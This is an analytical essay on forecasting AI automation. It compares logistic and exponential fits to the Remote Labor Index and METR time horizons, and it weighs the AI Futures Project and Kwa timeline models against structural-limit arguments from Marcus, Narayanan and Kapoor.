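It is harder than it sounds to find a test result that is three times as likely without a limit as with one. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months. A ceiling of 30% fits both figures exactly, so the rise is weaker evidence against a low ceiling than it looks.

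A logistic curve is S-shaped, starting out almost exponential and leveling off at a ceiling *L*. If the automation rate *y* follows a logistic curve, the ratio *y*/(*L* − *y*) grows by the same factor in every period of equal length. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio grew from 2.5/97.5, or 0.026, at launch to 15.8/84.2, or 0.188, eight months later, a factor of 7.3. Another eight months would bring it to 1.37, which means an automation rate of 58%. With a ceiling of 30%, the ratio grew from 2.5/27.5 to 15.8/14.2, a factor of 12.2, and another eight months would bring the automation rate to only 28%.

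| Assumed ceiling | At launch | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 15.8% | 20% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 28% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 15.8% | 45% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 6.5% | 15.8% | 58% |

After four months, the curves for ceilings of 30% and 100% differ by less than two projects out of 240. The best agent around then, Claude Opus 4.6, completed ten projects, fewer than any of the curves implies. If we take that result at face value, it is about twice as likely with a ceiling of 100% as with one of 30%. But the test set-up changed before the July results, so even this weak evidence is doubtful. By about March 2027, the two curves will be 30 percentage points apart, and a single new result could show which fits better.

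(A pure exponential fits the two figures as well. It predicts 99.9% after 16 months and more than 600% after 24, so this particular trend has to bend.)

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why the problem is so general. A logistic curve grows at the rate

*k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*).

While *y* is small, the bracket is close to 1 whatever the ceiling *L*, so early data reveal the growth rate *k* but almost nothing about *L*. Better data may not help. On one type of curve, growth is exactly exponential until *y* reaches half the ceiling, and only then slows. Even perfect measurements of such a curve up to 15.8% couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 32% from one of 100%. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* proves a similar result for products that spread mainly by imitation. Forecasters can't predict how many customers will eventually adopt such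 a product until at least two-thirds of the time before growth peaks has passed.

Curve-fitters also tend to place the turning point too early. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to METR's time horizons and put the start of the slowdown at 6 June 2025. Their curve was much closer to the past data than METR's exponential, partly because they measured errors in minutes and only their curve was fitted to minimise those errors. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when growth starts to slow, and the best horizon in the summer of 2025 was a little over two hours, so the ceiling would have been about four or five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the same month the paper appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the forecast first place in a "hall of fame" of such mistakes.

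That is a little unfair, since Ge and colleagues said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They may also still be right about their broader idea, that progress is the product of several technologies, each of which grows fast and then levels off, so the total looks exponential as long as new breakthroughs arrive. The failed curve rules out a ceiling of a few hours but not one of a few months.

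If a forecaster can't tell from the data where a trend will end, they need a default. Astral Codex Ten proposes that a trend nobody understands has an even chance of continuing for as long again as it has already lasted. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted *t* years has an *s*/(*t* + *s*) chance of ending within the next *s* years. Counting from 2019, AI's rapid progress had lasted seven years by 2026, which gives it a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. The answer depends on which trend the forecaster counts. The faster doubling of time horizons since 2024 is only about three years old, which gives it a 40% chance of ending within two years.

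### How forecasting models represent a limit

Forecasters can model a complexity limit as a cap on the share of tasks that AI can do or as a cost that rises with the difficulty of the task, or they can leave it out. This choice can affect the forecast more than any of the data.

The AI Futures Project models the share of coding tasks that AI has automated as a logistic curve with a maximum above 100%, by default 105%, so AI automates all coding at some finite level of capability. Its forecasters chose a maximum above 100% because a maximum of exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that humans do better, which they find unrealistic. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary and uses 100%, so in his model AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it.

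Both models relate automation to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. With one plausible value for the steepness of Kwa's curve, the automated share is

*f* = *c* × √*m* / (1 + √*m*),

where *c* is the maximum and *m* is effective compute as a multiple of the level at which the curve is halfway to its maximum. This gives:

| Effective compute (*m*) | Maximum of 105% | Maximum of 100% | Maximum of 95% |
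|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 95.5% | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| 400 | 100% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 94.9% |

The columns in the top row are too close for any existing measurement to tell apart. In the bottom row, people do none of the tasks, one in 1,000, or one in 20. If the human tasks are the bottleneck, research can go at most 1,000 times as fast in the middle column and 20 times as fast in the last.

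A forecaster should cap automation below 100% only if a limit passes the five-question test, or if the law or customers reserve some tasks for people. Most theoretical results about agents should instead be modeled as added costs, because long chains of thought, repeated attempts and votes all use more computation to improve reliability. If a task would cost 1,000 times what a person charges, and efficiency improves fivefold a year, as Kwa assumes for early 2026, the agent becomes competitive after ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 years. Such a limit delays automation but doesn't prevent it, unless the cost grows so fast with the size of the task that no plausible improvement could offset it. The forecaster should leave out limits that apply equally to people and ordinary computers, because they don't affect who does the work.

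### The case for extrapolating

Forecasters who extrapolate have a good recent record, since forecasts of AI's measured abilities have mostly been too low. They also don't need to assume that AI will ever do everything. In Kwa's model, humans always do some of the work and the growth of time horizons never accelerates, yet the median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. The model has only eight adjustable inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. Kwa's inputs are mostly educated guesses, but changing any one of them within its plausible range seldom moves the date past the mid-2030s. Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

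The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a milestone called the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The project originally relied on time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kwa found that the assumption about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that these programmers work twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow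 from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

This estimate is not very sensitive to the starting speed-up. METR's trial with programmers found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay the milestone by about two years. A cap on the share of work AI can do would affect the estimate far more, because by Amdahl's law the speed-up could never pass 10 if that share were at most 90%.

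Kokotajlo is struck that time horizons, speed-ups and AI companies' revenue all lead to about the same date. Agreement between independent arguments is valuable because if two arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 4%. But these three depend on one forecaster's guesses and on the same few AI models, so they could easily share a flaw. The project concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards what they already believed when they chose their inputs.

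They also grade their own predictions, which makes them easier to trust. By their count, progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario. All their dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone forecasting what will actually happen has to add time for regulation and other deliberate delays.

A forecaster can extrapolate a trend and still expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) would take up a large share of the available computing power. After 2030, continuing to scale up would cost trillions of dollars. A slowdown for reasons like these would look much like a ceiling on a graph, but it wouldn't help confirm a theorem about complexity.

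The way people measure progress can also change the shape of a trend. Nguyen and Fithian accept that time horizons have grown exponentially, but find that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If week-long tasks are unusually hard or easy for their length, growth in time horizons will slow or speed up even if underlying progress stays steady.

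### The case for structural limits

The people who give most weight to structural arguments don't rely on the Sikka theorem. Marcus argues that language models are too erratic to be reliable on their own. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. He graded his own predictions, but they are dated and anyone can check them. By November his argument was more economic. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he allows that reliability may be improving but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are spending.

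Marcus's position is compatible with a great deal of automation. If Claude Code works because it combines a language model with ordinary code, as he says, engineers can keep adding such code. Progress would then depend on engineering for each kind of work and would be slower where nobody can write down the rules.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for doubt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy without becoming a separate, superintelligent actor. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects future jobs to be radically different but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, add that developers can choose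 whether to build AI that replaces workers or helps them, and call some attempts to automate all labour "deeply unpromising" for technical and economic reasons.

The best evidence for this view is that agents score high on tests but produce little finished work. This kind of argument doesn't depend on any particular model's design, so it can still hold after a new model is released.

Theoretical arguments for a ceiling seldom say where it is, and without that, no automation rate below 100% can prove them wrong. Astral Codex Ten reasonably argues that people who expect a ceiling should either model what drives progress, including data centres and algorithms, and show where it stops, or explain why they don't expect an unexplained trend to last about as long as it already has. Narayanan does name a condition that would overturn his view, a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in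 which AI systems build better AI systems. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, is the kind of evidence to watch, though the speedup isn't a discontinuity.

The two camps disagree less about programmers than it seems. A company might reach Kokotajlo's Automated Coder milestone without dismissing anyone, because it could prefer losing its engineers to losing its AI and still get more done with both. So the milestone could be reached even if AI never replaces software engineers, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict in the title of their June 2026 essay "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", listed in *At a glance*.

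### What should change their minds

Forecasters can make the disagreement more useful by saying in advance which results would move them.

| Measure | Should move those who extrapolate towards a limit | Should move those who expect a limit away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index around March 2027, with the July 2026 set-up | Below 30% | Above 50% |
| Time horizons | The 80% horizon stalls for a year while the 50% horizon grows | Horizons at 95% or 99% success, once somebody measures them, grow just as fast |
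| Speed-up of programmers at AI companies | Stays below 10 as models improve | Passes 20 in measured output, not just in staff surveys |
| Short jobs that agents fail today, such as transcribing music | Several new generations of models fail them too | Agents learn them without software built for each job |
| Human checks on agents' work | Firms keep them even as agents become cheaper | Firms drop them where mistakes are expensive, and losses don't rise |
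| AI's effect on AI research | Progress stays at about twice its earlier speed | Progress keeps accelerating |

High scores on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* need careful interpretation. Evaluators compare an agent's work on each project with that of one professional, whom a client had already paid. A second professional wouldn't always match that standard, so if the agents' success rate levelled off at 80%, they might have caught up with people. Giving some of the projects to other freelancers would show how often people meet the standard. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, so even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that agents could fully automate freelance work.

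Slow progress should lead a forecaster to predict a later date and to be less certain of it. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data would probably make it slightly more confident if its predicted dates stayed the same or moved closer. If they moved further away, it might become less confident, because the possible dates would spread over more years.

A forecaster should barely update on a new theorem about a single forward pass or a Lean proof of another famous conjecture. One disappointing model doesn't establish a ceiling either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tell readers who adopted the normal-technology view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may not have understood that view.
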